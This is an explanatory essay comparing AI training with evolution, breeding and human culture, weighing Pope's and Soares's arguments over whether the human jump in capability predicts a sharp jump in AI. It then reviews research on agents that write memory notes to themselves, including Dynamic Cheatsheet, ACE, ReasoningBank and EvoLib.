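Other writers compare developers to breeders. The basic equation for breeding is R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of variation in the trait that offspring reliably inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. If a breeder picks dogs 5 centimetres taller than average, and h² is 0.4, their puppies will grow up to be, on average, 2 centimetres taller than the previous generation. Reeve's *Predicting long-term response to selection* points out that Lande's equation is the version for several traits at once. Breeding and wild selection therefore share their mathematics, but in breeding a person decides what counts as fitness.

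Dog breeding is an appealing comparison because breeders choose what to select for. Natural selection favoured wolves that left descendants in the wild, but breeders selected dogs for how they behaved around people. Developers likewise choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour that earns a high score. The comparison to a lifetime of learning leaves out this control, because a child's genes largely determine what the child finds rewarding, and parents can't rewrite those genes.

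Breeding is still a poor guide to the speed of gradient descent, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear and then wait a generation to use it. A breeder also can't get the contents of a dictionary into a dog's genome, so the storage limit separates breeding from training, just as it separates wild evolution from training.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Genetic evolution | A human lifetime | Training a language model |
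| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the store | About 0.8 gigabytes | Uncertain, but probably far larger | 350 gigabytes for GPT-3 |
| Information per update | How many offspring one organism leaves | Error and reward signals in the brain | A correction to every weight from each batch |
| What disappears, and when | What an organism learned, when it dies | What nobody else learned or wrote down, at death | The context, when a session ends; the weights, when developers start a new model from scratch |
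| Who chooses what survives | Nobody, except in breeding | Inborn drives, teachers and the learner | Developers, through the data and the scoring |
| Can the outer process inspect the result? | No; a breeder can watch behaviour | Teachers can watch behaviour | Developers can test behaviour and examine the weights |

The lifetime comparison fits better on the first two features. But training may give even more detailed feedback than a brain gets, since neuroscientists don't know whether the brain calculates anything like an exact gradient.

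Buckman's mapping is most convincing on erasure. What a model learns in a session disappears when the session ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with the animal. However, developers discard the old weights and start from random ones when they train a new model, which evolution never does with a genome. In that respect, the end of a model is more like the death of a person whose books survive.

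Breeding is the closest comparison for who does the choosing. None of the comparisons fits the last feature well, because a breeder or a teacher sees only behaviour, while developers can also measure and change what happens inside the network, though they often can't interpret what they find there. Byrnes gives a reason to expect people to step in more as the inner learner gets slower. If each run of the learner took months, an automatic search would get only dozens of bits of feedback in any time that developers would accept, a limit evolution didn't face. Developers would instead look at each run and redesign the system by hand.

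Two features matter most for predicting speed: how much information can be stored and how much each update adds. A model trained by gradient descent can store much of what people have learned and learns it directly from text, so in these two respects training is more like a lifetime of learning than like genetic evolution.

### Culture or a notebook?

If training is like a lifetime, an AI system's notes are like a person's notebook. The coding agent had already learned what Redis was from its training on human writing. Its note added a useful local detail, that these particular tests needed Redis. By this analogy, notes would help an AI system forget less, but wouldn't produce advances comparable to the rise of civilisation.

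The ratio of inner to outer steps also differs. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. In GPT-3's pretraining, the inner learner read at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one stretch of text before gradient descent changed the weights. Even if each token counts as a whole brain update, a context of a million tokens would still provide about a thousand times fewer updates than the human figure. The gap between inner and outer learning is therefore much smaller for gradient descent than it was for evolution, so less learning is lost that notes could have preserved.

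Buckman's mapping seems to fit better once a model is in use, because its weights may then stay fixed for months while many copies of it work. If those copies read and improve one another's notes, the notebook becomes something closer to culture. Even then, they would be adding to what the model had already learned from much of human writing. Early humans had no such inheritance, which is one reason Pope expects no comparable jump from AI.

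## Does the human jump in capability predict a similar jump in AI?

Pope was answering a forecast that Soares published in 2022. Soares treats humans as the one real example of intelligence developing, and he is struck by how abruptly it happened. Natural selection had been shaping animals for hundreds of millions of years when the abilities of a single species rose sharply. He expects some AI system to make a similar jump.

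Soares's reason is that accurate thinking, like arithmetic, has a simple logical structure. Very different kinds of training should therefore push a system towards the same habits of thought, which should work even in fields it never trained on. He compares this to a well that systems slide into once they get close. Natural selection reached the well without being aimed at it, and he thinks humans haven't slid very far down, which leaves AI room to go further. The argument doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

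Soares also lists the replies he usually hears: perhaps natural selection is a clumsy optimiser, perhaps humans weren't so far above the trend, or perhaps humans got their power from inventing culture, and nothing that develops inside an existing culture can do the same. He declines to argue with any of these in that essay. Pope's post is essentially a detailed version of the reply about culture.

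The two disagree about where the jump came from. Soares attributes it to something that human minds have and chimpanzee minds lack. The timing is a problem for this view, because our species is roughly 300,000 years old, while farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing a little over 5,000. Human brains changed far too little in the last 12,000 years to account for cities and rockets. But teaching chimpanzees doesn't give them human abilities, so a difference between brains must be part of the explanation.

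### How culture could have caused the jump

Pope starts with animals that have no culture, so what each one learns is lost when it dies. Over millions of years, brains got steadily better at learning, but this made little lasting difference because each new brain had to start from almost nothing.

Humans then became able to teach their children a useful share of what they knew. The children had better material to learn from, and knowledge began to grow at the pace of learning in brains instead of the pace of genetic evolution. On Pope's account, brains had always done a huge amount of learning, and the change was that some of it now passed to the next generation. To an outside observer this would look like a sudden leap in intelligence, even though brains hadn't suddenly improved.

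Pope's factor of 100,000 assumes that the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation and that one part in 10,000, or about 120,000 updates' worth, is passed on. The conclusion that culture outpaces genetic evolution doesn't depend much on either guess, because with everything else fixed, culture stays ahead until less than one part in 1.2 billion is passed on.

The assumption that one brain update equals one generation of selection matters much more. If we count bits instead, and each brain update leaves one lasting bit, culture gains about 120,000 bits per generation from each person. If selection adds one bit per generation, as Kimura argued, Pope's figure holds. If it adds the 10,000 bits that MacKay's model allows with recombination, culture is only 12 times faster. If each brain update leaves only a hundredth of a bit, culture is slower than selection at MacKay's rate.

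Pope doesn't say how much information the brain stores in each update. He also counts only one brain, although millions of people learn at once (mostly the same things) and selection acts on all of them together. The factor of 100,000 is therefore an illustration of his mechanism, not a measurement.

### Why Pope thinks AI has no such reserve

To repeat the human pattern, a developer would have to train many learners from scratch for billions of steps each, adjust the learning method once, delete all the learners, and start over. Pope agrees that such a system would jump in capability as soon as its learners could pass on some of what they had learned, but he thinks nobody would build it because it wastes nearly all of its computing power.

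Developers instead settle the details on small models, then put most of their compute into training one large model. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope also cites Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a method for producing networks that adapt quickly to new tasks. It used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner learning than on the outer, and a later study got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. This suggests that researchers have had little reason to build a system with a split between inner and outer learning as uneven as evolution's, though it is weak evidence about what future systems could do.

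Developers do discard some learning when they start each new model from random weights, but Pope argues that compute grows too fast for this to matter much. If each model takes ten times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their training perfectly would add only 11%. With threefold growth it would add 50%, which is useful but far smaller than the human jump in capability.

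He also guessed that OpenAI used less compute to tune GPT-4's design than for the final training run. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Epoch AI's comparison of research and training compute found that final runs were also a small share of such spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures cover whole companies, so they don't directly test his guess about GPT-4. Experiments also keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the same spending can produce less computation. Whatever the split, researchers keep an experiment's results after they delete its weights, while what an animal has learned is lost if it dies without teaching anyone.

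In the comments under Pope's post, one reader asked another, whom the post had persuaded to give up evolutionary analogies, whether reasoning models made those analogies more convincing again. These models can write very long chains of thought on a hard problem before training updates their weights, which looks more like a lifetime between steps of evolution. The other reader answered that training can respond to what the model wrote along the way, while evolution has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also doesn't go back to random weights after each problem.

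### Is the human jump evidence at all?

Pope concludes that if we understand why human capability jumped, and the cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers, he says, can learn practically nothing from its record.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), thinks they would learn a good deal about whether to trust car makers. He also argues that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect slow and steady progress in AI, so our fast history must count at least a little in the other direction.

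In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Pope answers with an argument about probabilities. He thinks culture was bound to make humans jump in capability whether or not systems of this kind have a general tendency to jump, so the human jump isn't evidence of such a tendency. For example, someone might give the tendency a 20% chance before looking at human history, and assume that it would have made the human jump certain. On Pope's view, seeing the jump leaves that chance at 20%. As Pope describes Soares's view, the jump would have been very unlikely without the tendency. If that chance was 1%, seeing the jump raises the 20% to 96%. If culture alone had an even chance of producing the jump, the 20% rises to 33%.

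This also answers Mowshowitz's alternative history, because a slow civilisation was never a real possibility if the jump was practically certain either way. But Pope's conclusion then requires near-certainty that he has explained the human case, which is hard to get from an argument about prehistory. A smaller problem is that the same comment says culture put about nine orders of magnitude more learning to use, which is the full billion. His own guess about how much learning survives supports only five.

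### Animals that already pass things on

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone understands the human jump well enough to predict a similar one in AI. Many animals pass on what they learned, or its effects, without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones affect her offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Since evolution produced so many ways to do this, Kulveit finds it suspicious that doing more of it should still have offered an enormous gain. He points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of monkey cortex, which seems to him like a lot of capacity for imitation.

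Pope replied that the animals were already passing on as much knowledge as they could. Suppose an ape species can pass on at most a hundred useful tricks. Its advantage over a species that passes on nothing will still be a hundred tricks after a thousand generations, so faster learning by individuals never becomes faster improvement by the species. Human culture could keep growing, which let humans improve faster as a species.

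Kulveit wasn't satisfied, because he thinks monkeys could transmit much more than they do. He argues that something other than limited capacity must have held them back, such as the downsides of passing on more.

A simple model shows how each of them could be partly right. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of the knowledge it inherits and adds one new unit. Total knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − r) units. A species that keeps half of what it inherits stops at 2 units, one that keeps 90% stops at 10, and one that keeps 99% stops at 100. Knowledge levels off in every case, as Pope says it does in animals, although no channel is full. Raising r from 90% to 99% also makes the ceiling ten times higher without individuals learning any faster.

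Kulveit suggests that culture is a search that runs across many brains at once and continues when any one of them dies. It found fire, symbolic language and trade. Our ancestors may have had all the capacity they needed but lacked one particular innovation. He imagines a world in which reciting a certain 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Nothing happens until somebody finds the string, and then change is sudden. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), an essay on the wider dispute, lists symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures as candidates for the human innovation.

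Pope responded that he had never tried to explain why humans in particular made the jump. He said that unused learning was necessary for it, but that other things may have been too. That is a reasonable defence of his mechanism, but it undermines his claim that human history should have no influence on forecasts. If the jump also needed an innovation that nobody has identified, he can't be confident that AI won't have an equivalent, though Kulveit's argument doesn't give a reason to expect one.

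### AI research, and a culture of AI's own

Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast, and he names two ways it might happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out new training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, a system might run a rapid cycle of biological experiments and learn from the results.

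He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly produce a learner orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also expects narrower gains, because people became capable in so many fields by gradually widening what they taught one another, and he thinks an AI would similarly need new data for each new field.

Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to culture. He compares AIs doing AI research to people working out how to train other people, and AIs gathering data to people preparing lessons for their children. He also objects to Pope's demand for a billionfold gap between inner and outer learning, because the inner process only needs to be better at what matters. An AI that could do a human researcher's job, but faster and in many copies, might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He would still consider the change sharp if automation spread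 from role to role over several years. In his rough chronology, farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries, and the human information age for decades.

The chronology is the weakest part of this argument, because people divide recent history more finely than distant history, and that alone would make the stages look shorter and shorter. The rest hardly depends on the comparison with humans, and Mowshowitz asks readers to ignore evolution when they consider it. Pope similarly argues that AI research would create a feedback loop that humans never had, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. This difference makes human history a worse guide to AI without making a jump in AI any smaller.

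This route is now part of at least one company's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. The plan is evidence of what the company is trying to do, but it is little evidence of how steep the improvement would be.

AI might also benefit from culture more directly. One reader of Pope's post suggested that a system could cross a threshold past which everything on the internet becomes much more useful to it. He imagined copies of his 12-year-old self with a thousand years to read the whole internet and doubted they would produce much of value. He thought copies of his 19-year-old self might, because they would have better judgement about what to read and how to divide the work. Another reader replied that developers can use each model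 to filter the training data for the next, which would make the benefit arrive gradually.

A comment under *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a closer parallel, in which developers train a model whose copies can't exchange memos and later let them do so. Each copy could then use what the others had been working out alone. This is the human pattern as Pope describes it, and the size of the jump would depend on how much the copies had been learning separately.

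### What progress needs besides transmission

In a January 2025 review, Byrnes identifies a different gap in Pope's account. Scientific progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them indefinitely. Genetic evolution does the same three things with gene variants. Byrnes thinks Pope discusses at length how people generate and transmit ideas but leaves out selection and open-ended accumulation. Language models resemble humans in how much they can absorb from others, but a system that can't tell which of its own ideas are sound will accumulate nonsense unless people correct it.

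Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, also improved without human examples, because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won. Proof-checking software such as Lean can provide a similar check in formal mathematics, but law, military strategy and running a business have no equivalent. Mathematicians also worked without Lean for centuries, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together, which Byrnes calls discernment.

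Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a system can teach itself in any field where it judges its outputs better than it produces them. It can generate many attempts, score them, and train on the best. Byrnes thinks this overlooks that judgement itself improves with practice, even when no outside check is available. He also rejects the idea that the supply of new data limits progress. Some scientists learn much more from each measurement than others, and sometimes the data needed to answer a question is already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly.

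He sees some truth in the objection that fields without clear experimental tests have made no real progress in fifty years, but thinks it is far too strong. He may overestimate discernment. A bad idea in mathematics tends to lead to a contradiction eventually, but nothing comparable exposes a bad business plan before the business goes bankrupt.

If Byrnes is right about selection, modest improvements in judgement could have large effects. Suppose each new idea depends on the one before, and 90% of the ideas a system accepts are sound. A chain of ten ideas will then be entirely sound about 35% of the time. If 99% are sound, that rises to about 90%, and a chain of a hundred will be entirely sound about 37% of the time. A system with better judgement could therefore get much further on its own without a reserve of wasted learning to draw on, so showing that AI has no such reserve doesn't rule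 out a jump. The change might still be gradual, because judgement could improve slowly and in one field after another.

Byrnes judged that the models available to the public in January 2025 did not combine generation, selection and open-ended accumulation to any significant degree. They lacked selection that lasts. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can take it out of the textbooks. A model could correct a mistaken belief only within a context window, or when its developers retrained it. Byrnes allowed that unreleased models might already be doing better.

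Agents with memory files have since gained a form of selection whose results persist. If the coding agent finds that its note about Redis is out of date, it can correct the line, and the next session will read the corrected version. This doesn't show whether the agent judges well enough to improve its notes over many sessions, or whether the improvements would keep building on each other.

### What deployed agents discard

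Pope's argument is about training, and he made it in April 2023, when a typical chatbot session contained little worth keeping. Even then, Kulveit thought that AI systems were wasting learning. If you explained something new to GPT-4, the explanation didn't carry over to your next chat. The coding agent that needed half an hour to find out about Redis could lose more this way. Unless it saves notes, a deployed agent resembles Pope's animals without culture more closely than anything in training does.

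Some of what an agent does survives after a session ends. The repaired code stays in the project, and the programmer may remember what went wrong. Developers can also train later models on records of sessions they are allowed to use. The rest is lost, and how much that matters depends on how much useful learning it contained.

The closest available figures compare the compute companies use to serve users with the compute they use for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, and that research and training took a higher share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and relies partly on its own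 estimates. The table counts free access to Claude as serving users.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Serving as a share of research and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 100% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 51% |

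In Pope's account of evolution, inner learning exceeded outer learning by about a billion to one. In AI, the compute that serves users is at most about equal to the compute that goes into building models. If all of the compute serving users produced lessons, and those lessons were worth as much as the same amount of research and training, saving them all would be like roughly doubling the compute OpenAI used to build models in 2025. That would be a big gain, but it supports Pope's view that AI has no untapped source of learning on the human scale.

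However, compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A model may answer the same question for a million people and learn nothing useful, while a single session inside a company's private software, costing a few cents, may turn up a fact that no amount of pretraining would have supplied. The division of compute between research and serving users also doesn't match the division between lessons that reach the weights and lessons that are lost. Tom's Hardware counts Anthropic's own use of Claude as research, so lessons that agents lose inside the company don't fall under serving users. A lot of research compute also goes into rollouts for reinforcement learning, and some of what the model works out in those does reach its weights.

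How much agents lose by forgetting what they learn between sessions is therefore unknown. Measuring it would require finding out how often they have to relearn something from an earlier session, and whether keeping the lesson would do more than save time. If an agent spends half an hour in each of a hundred sessions relearning the same fact about Redis, writing that fact in a file would save nearly 50 hours, but the agent would be no more capable in the hundredth session than in the second.

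## How do AI systems learn by writing notes to themselves?

For notes to do for AI agents what culture did for humans, they would have to both save an agent time and make it more capable. Several research groups have measured how much an agent's own notes improve its later work while its weights stay fixed.

### The note-taking cycle

Most of these systems repeat roughly the same seven steps, and any of them can go wrong.

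| Step | What the coding agent does | How the step can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | Runs the API tests, which fail, and eventually starts Redis | Nothing it tries works, so it has no success to learn from |
| Feedback | Sees the tests pass | The project has no good tests, and the agent misjudges its own work |
| Reflection | Works out that starting Redis made the difference | It credits some other change it made at the same time |
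| Writing | Writes that the API tests require Redis | It leaves out a condition and writes that all tests do |
| Storage | Saves the line in a file | The file grows too long to load |
| Retrieval | Loads the line in the next session | It misses the line, or loads unrelated notes that mislead it |
| Revision | Corrects the line when the project drops Redis | It damages good notes while rewriting the file |

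The agent can store the lesson in several forms. A raw log would be the whole transcript of the half hour. A summary would record that the tests failed until the agent started Redis, and a rule would be an instruction for the next session to start Redis first. A reusable skill would be a script that starts Redis and then runs the tests. Logs keep details that may matter later, but they are long and mostly irrelevant. Summaries and rules are short because the agent has guessed what will matter. Mistakes in a script are often easier to notice than mistakes in advice, since a broken script usually crashes.

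Most later systems that write notes to themselves build on two from 2023, Reflexion and Voyager. In Reflexion, a model wrote down why an attempt had failed and read that note before trying the same task again. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working programs that its later programs could call.

### A stored script and an empty cheatsheet

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models a memory that they updated as they worked through a test. The models had no access to the correct answers, so they had to judge for themselves what was worth keeping.

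The largest gain came in Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without the memory and 99% with it. Early in the test, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it from then on. The program works for any four numbers but doesn't help with other tasks. GPT-4o could already write the program, and the memory mainly got it to use the program every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

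The system also gave models better instructions, so the researchers ran a control with the same instructions and an empty memory. GPT-4o solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles in this control, so most of its improvement came from the memory. The results on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, are less impressive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 23.3% to 50% on the 30 questions from 2024, but it got 36.7% with an empty memory. Half of the gain came from the instructions, and the other half, from the memory, amounts to four questions.

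Notes sometimes lowered a model's score. GPT-4o's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44% with one version of the memory. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worse on the 2024 AIME questions with either version than with no memory. Suzgun and colleagues think small models produce too few correct solutions to fill a memory with good advice.

### How rewriting destroys notes

In one version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites the whole memory after every problem. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a case in which this failed on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps such as email. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored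 with no memory. They call this context collapse. Suzgun and colleagues had seen a related failure, in which a model wrote that it was keeping the earlier notes instead of copying them out.

Even without a sudden collapse, a model that rewrites all its notes risks losing some with every rewrite. If each note has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, only about 37% of the original notes will remain after a hundred rewrites. If the model also adds one note per rewrite, the store levels off at about a hundred notes, just as an animal species' knowledge levels off when each generation loses a share of what it inherits.

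Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids this by making small edits to a list, so changing one entry leaves the rest unchanged. The model attempts a task, reflects on the result in a separate step, and then proposes a few short entries. Ordinary code, not the model, adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the model.

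On AppWorld's normal test tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7% with no notes, 67.3% with ACE but without its small, itemised edits, and 76.2% with the full system. The edits therefore account for about 70% of the gain.

They don't stop an agent from writing bad notes. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3% when ACE had correct answers to learn from, but fell to 67.3% when it updated its notes during the test without seeing any answers. This is less of a problem on AppWorld because the agent can see whether its code ran. ACE can also tolerate some bad advice. When the researchers deliberately inserted harmful reflections at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was still 76.1%, but it dropped to 66.7% when they did so at every step.

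In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad feedback as a cause. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems. They then gave the model the correct solutions and had it turn them into lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it drew its lessons from all the solutions together, but when it updated its notes after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round.

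They repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% may be somewhat inflated because they chose puzzles that the model had solved without notes, but this can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

Models did this damage by combining lessons from different kinds of problems, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitting their notes too closely to a narrow run of examples. Giving a coding agent full control over its memory didn't solve the problem either. The table shows accuracy on a longer stream of ARC-AGI puzzles.

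| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

We should expect some decline from the best score, because picking the highest of many scores tends to select a lucky one. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer, and only Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher in the last column than in the first.

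Keeping raw logs is a simple alternative to writing notes. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 66% without notes and 73% with all the logs in its context. With ACE's notes, it scored 76% when ACE had correct solutions to learn from, but only 65% when it didn't. That is much less encouraging than the original ACE results, in which a different model kept most of its gain without correct solutions.

Suzgun and colleagues had found that logs did worse than edited notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME questions with its full history in context, and 50% with the edited memory. The two teams' results may differ because Suzgun and colleagues' logs contained the model's own answers, most of which were probably wrong, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose logs they had reason to think were useful. Logs also grow without limit, so an agent that works for years will have to condense them.

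### Do the lessons carry over to other tasks?

Notes can raise an AI system's test score without containing any general lesson. The test may repeat nearly identical tasks, or the note-taking system may use more computation than the system it is compared with.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to store strategies instead of particular answers. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes a few short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For a new task, the system looks up notes from similar earlier tasks. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54% to 57.4%.

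Failed attempts were useful. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% when it took notes only on successes and 49.7% when it also took notes on failures. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but in simulations, results changed little as its accuracy varied between 70% and 90%.

WebArena's tasks on a single site have a lot in common, so the tasks that span several sites are a better test of general lessons. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 10.3% to 13.8% on these, but there are only 29 of them, so that is one extra success. Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, includes a test on unfamiliar kinds of sites. The share of individual steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right there rose from 31.9% to 36.6%, which is some evidence that strategies carry over. But it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1%.

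*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's EvoLib, which builds a shared library of skills and written insights from a model's own attempts, and compares it with other methods at equal cost. On problems from HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, EvoLib raised o4-mini's accuracy from 57% to 77.4%. But o4-mini reached 74.2% without notes when it made many independent attempts and chose the answer that looked best, so most of the improvement came from extra attempts. EvoLib did better on PDDL, a set of planning tasks that the agent attempts only once each. It raised the success rate there from 62.8% to 72.8%, compared with 65% for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

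The most informative control gave each problem its own library, so the model could learn from its earlier attempts at that problem but not from other problems. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks, the model did worse with separate libraries than with the shared one, especially with more computation. Some lessons must therefore have been useful for more than one problem, although all the problems came from the same benchmark.

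The table puts the main results next to the best alternative that each team tested. All figures are percentages.

| System and task | Model | No notes | With notes | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 99.0 | 19.0, empty memory |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, AIME 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 50.0 | 43.3, unedited past answers |
| ACE, AppWorld average | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 51.9, Dynamic Cheatsheet |
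| ReasoningBank, WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 44.1, stored routines |
| EvoLib, HMMT | o4-mini | 57.0 | 77.4 | 74.2, many attempts |
| EvoLib, PDDL | o4-mini | 62.8 | 72.8 | 65.0, Dynamic Cheatsheet |

Except in Game of 24, the alternatives achieve a good part of the gain. Notes help, but by less than the difference between the columns with and without them suggests.

### Which notes are worth keeping?

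Byrnes argued that progress requires selecting good ideas as well as generating and sharing them. EvoLib does this by giving each note a weight. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with a different sample of notes in its prompt, and EvoLib compares the scores. A note's estimated value for later work is

ln(average score with the note) − ln(average score without it),

averaged over the problems where the model used it. If attempts score 0.8 on average with the note and 0.4 without it, the value is ln 2, or about 0.69. Skills also earn credit when the solution they came from scored above average. Notes with more weight appear in prompts more often, so outdated ones fade without anyone deleting them.

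Microsoft Research's *EvoLib* (2026) also merges similar notes into more general ones. The paper presents merging and weighting as the difference between learning and just storing more memories. Performance on BigCodeBench Hard fell when the researchers turned merging off, so rewriting notes isn't always harmful. This may be partly because each merge changes only one entry.

This method's weakness is that the model produces the scores itself. For programming tasks, it writes tests and counts how many a solution passes. On BigCodeBench Hard, these scores would rank a correct solution above an incorrect one only about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o still improved from 29.7% to 40.8% on this benchmark, compared with 37.2% from choosing the best of many attempts. Xu and colleagues credit the averaging, which limits the effect of any single misjudgement.

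Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, judged notes by the agent's actual success on practice tasks instead. For each task, they randomly included or left out blocks of notes, then compared how often the agent succeeded with and without each block. They tested two memory systems with three models on three benchmarks. Average success was 54.1% without notes, 55.5% with all of them, and 53.8% when the agent decided which to keep. A method that included keeping the blocks that helped in the experiment reached 66.9%.

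The same note-writing procedure could produce helpful notes in one run and terrible ones in another. The worst set lowered the agent's score by 69.6 percentage points compared with using no notes. To guard against this, the method develops several sets and uses whichever version does best on new practice tasks, or no notes if the agent does better without them. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding very bad notes.

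These results suggest that the agents were much better at writing notes than at telling which ones were good. Experiments can make up for this, but they can require thousands of practice tasks with reliable scores, even for a note written after a single attempt. Suppose an agent solves 35 of 50 tasks with a note and 25 of 50 without it. The estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. Detecting a benefit of 2 points with the same confidence would take about 5,000 tasks in each group, although the same tasks can test many notes at once.

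### Training a model to take better notes

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to take better notes. The model writes files while it works on a long task. Rewarding it for success on the task reinforces its choices about what to write down and when to look it up, so nobody has to label individual notes as good or bad.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a system that trained one model in four environments at once, using a coding agent's ordinary file operations. The 4-billion-weight version had the highest average success rate across the four environments, ahead of memory systems that needed no training. Two of the trained models were also competitive with much larger ones on separate tests of software engineering and machine learning. Much of the advantage came from file-handling habits the models had learned in pretraining.

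The experiment shows that training can help a model work past the limits of its context window, but the files lasted for only one task, so it didn't test whether training produces notes worth keeping for years. The largest model had 9 billion weights, and bigger models may gain less. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) is about learning to consolidate memories offline. It cites Memory-R1 and Mem-α, two other projects that apply reinforcement learning to memory.

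Another option is to improve the instructions for taking notes without changing the weights. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that an automated search for better instructions reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

Developers can keep improving a model's ability to learn from notes through reinforcement learning, which complicates the idea that improvement will eventually happen at the learner's pace. If poor judgement about notes holds agents back, some of the improvement will still have to come from gradient descent.

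### What products do

Commercial products already contain parts of the cycle. Claude Code keeps its notes in separate files, so a bad edit to one leaves the others intact. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, describes a memory tool that Anthropic offers. Models can use it to create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later conversations.

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature reviews recent work instead of updating notes after every task. The ARC-AGI experiment gives some reason to prefer this approach, because GPT-5.4's lessons held up when it considered all the solutions together. But GPT-5.4 had correct solutions to work from, and an agent reviewing its own sessions often won't know which of its attempts were right.

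Users can delete bad notes from Claude Code's files. People can also inspect and edit EvoLib's library, and Xu and colleagues suggest studying human oversight of it in future work.

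## Can searching over prompts teach a system faster than gradient descent?

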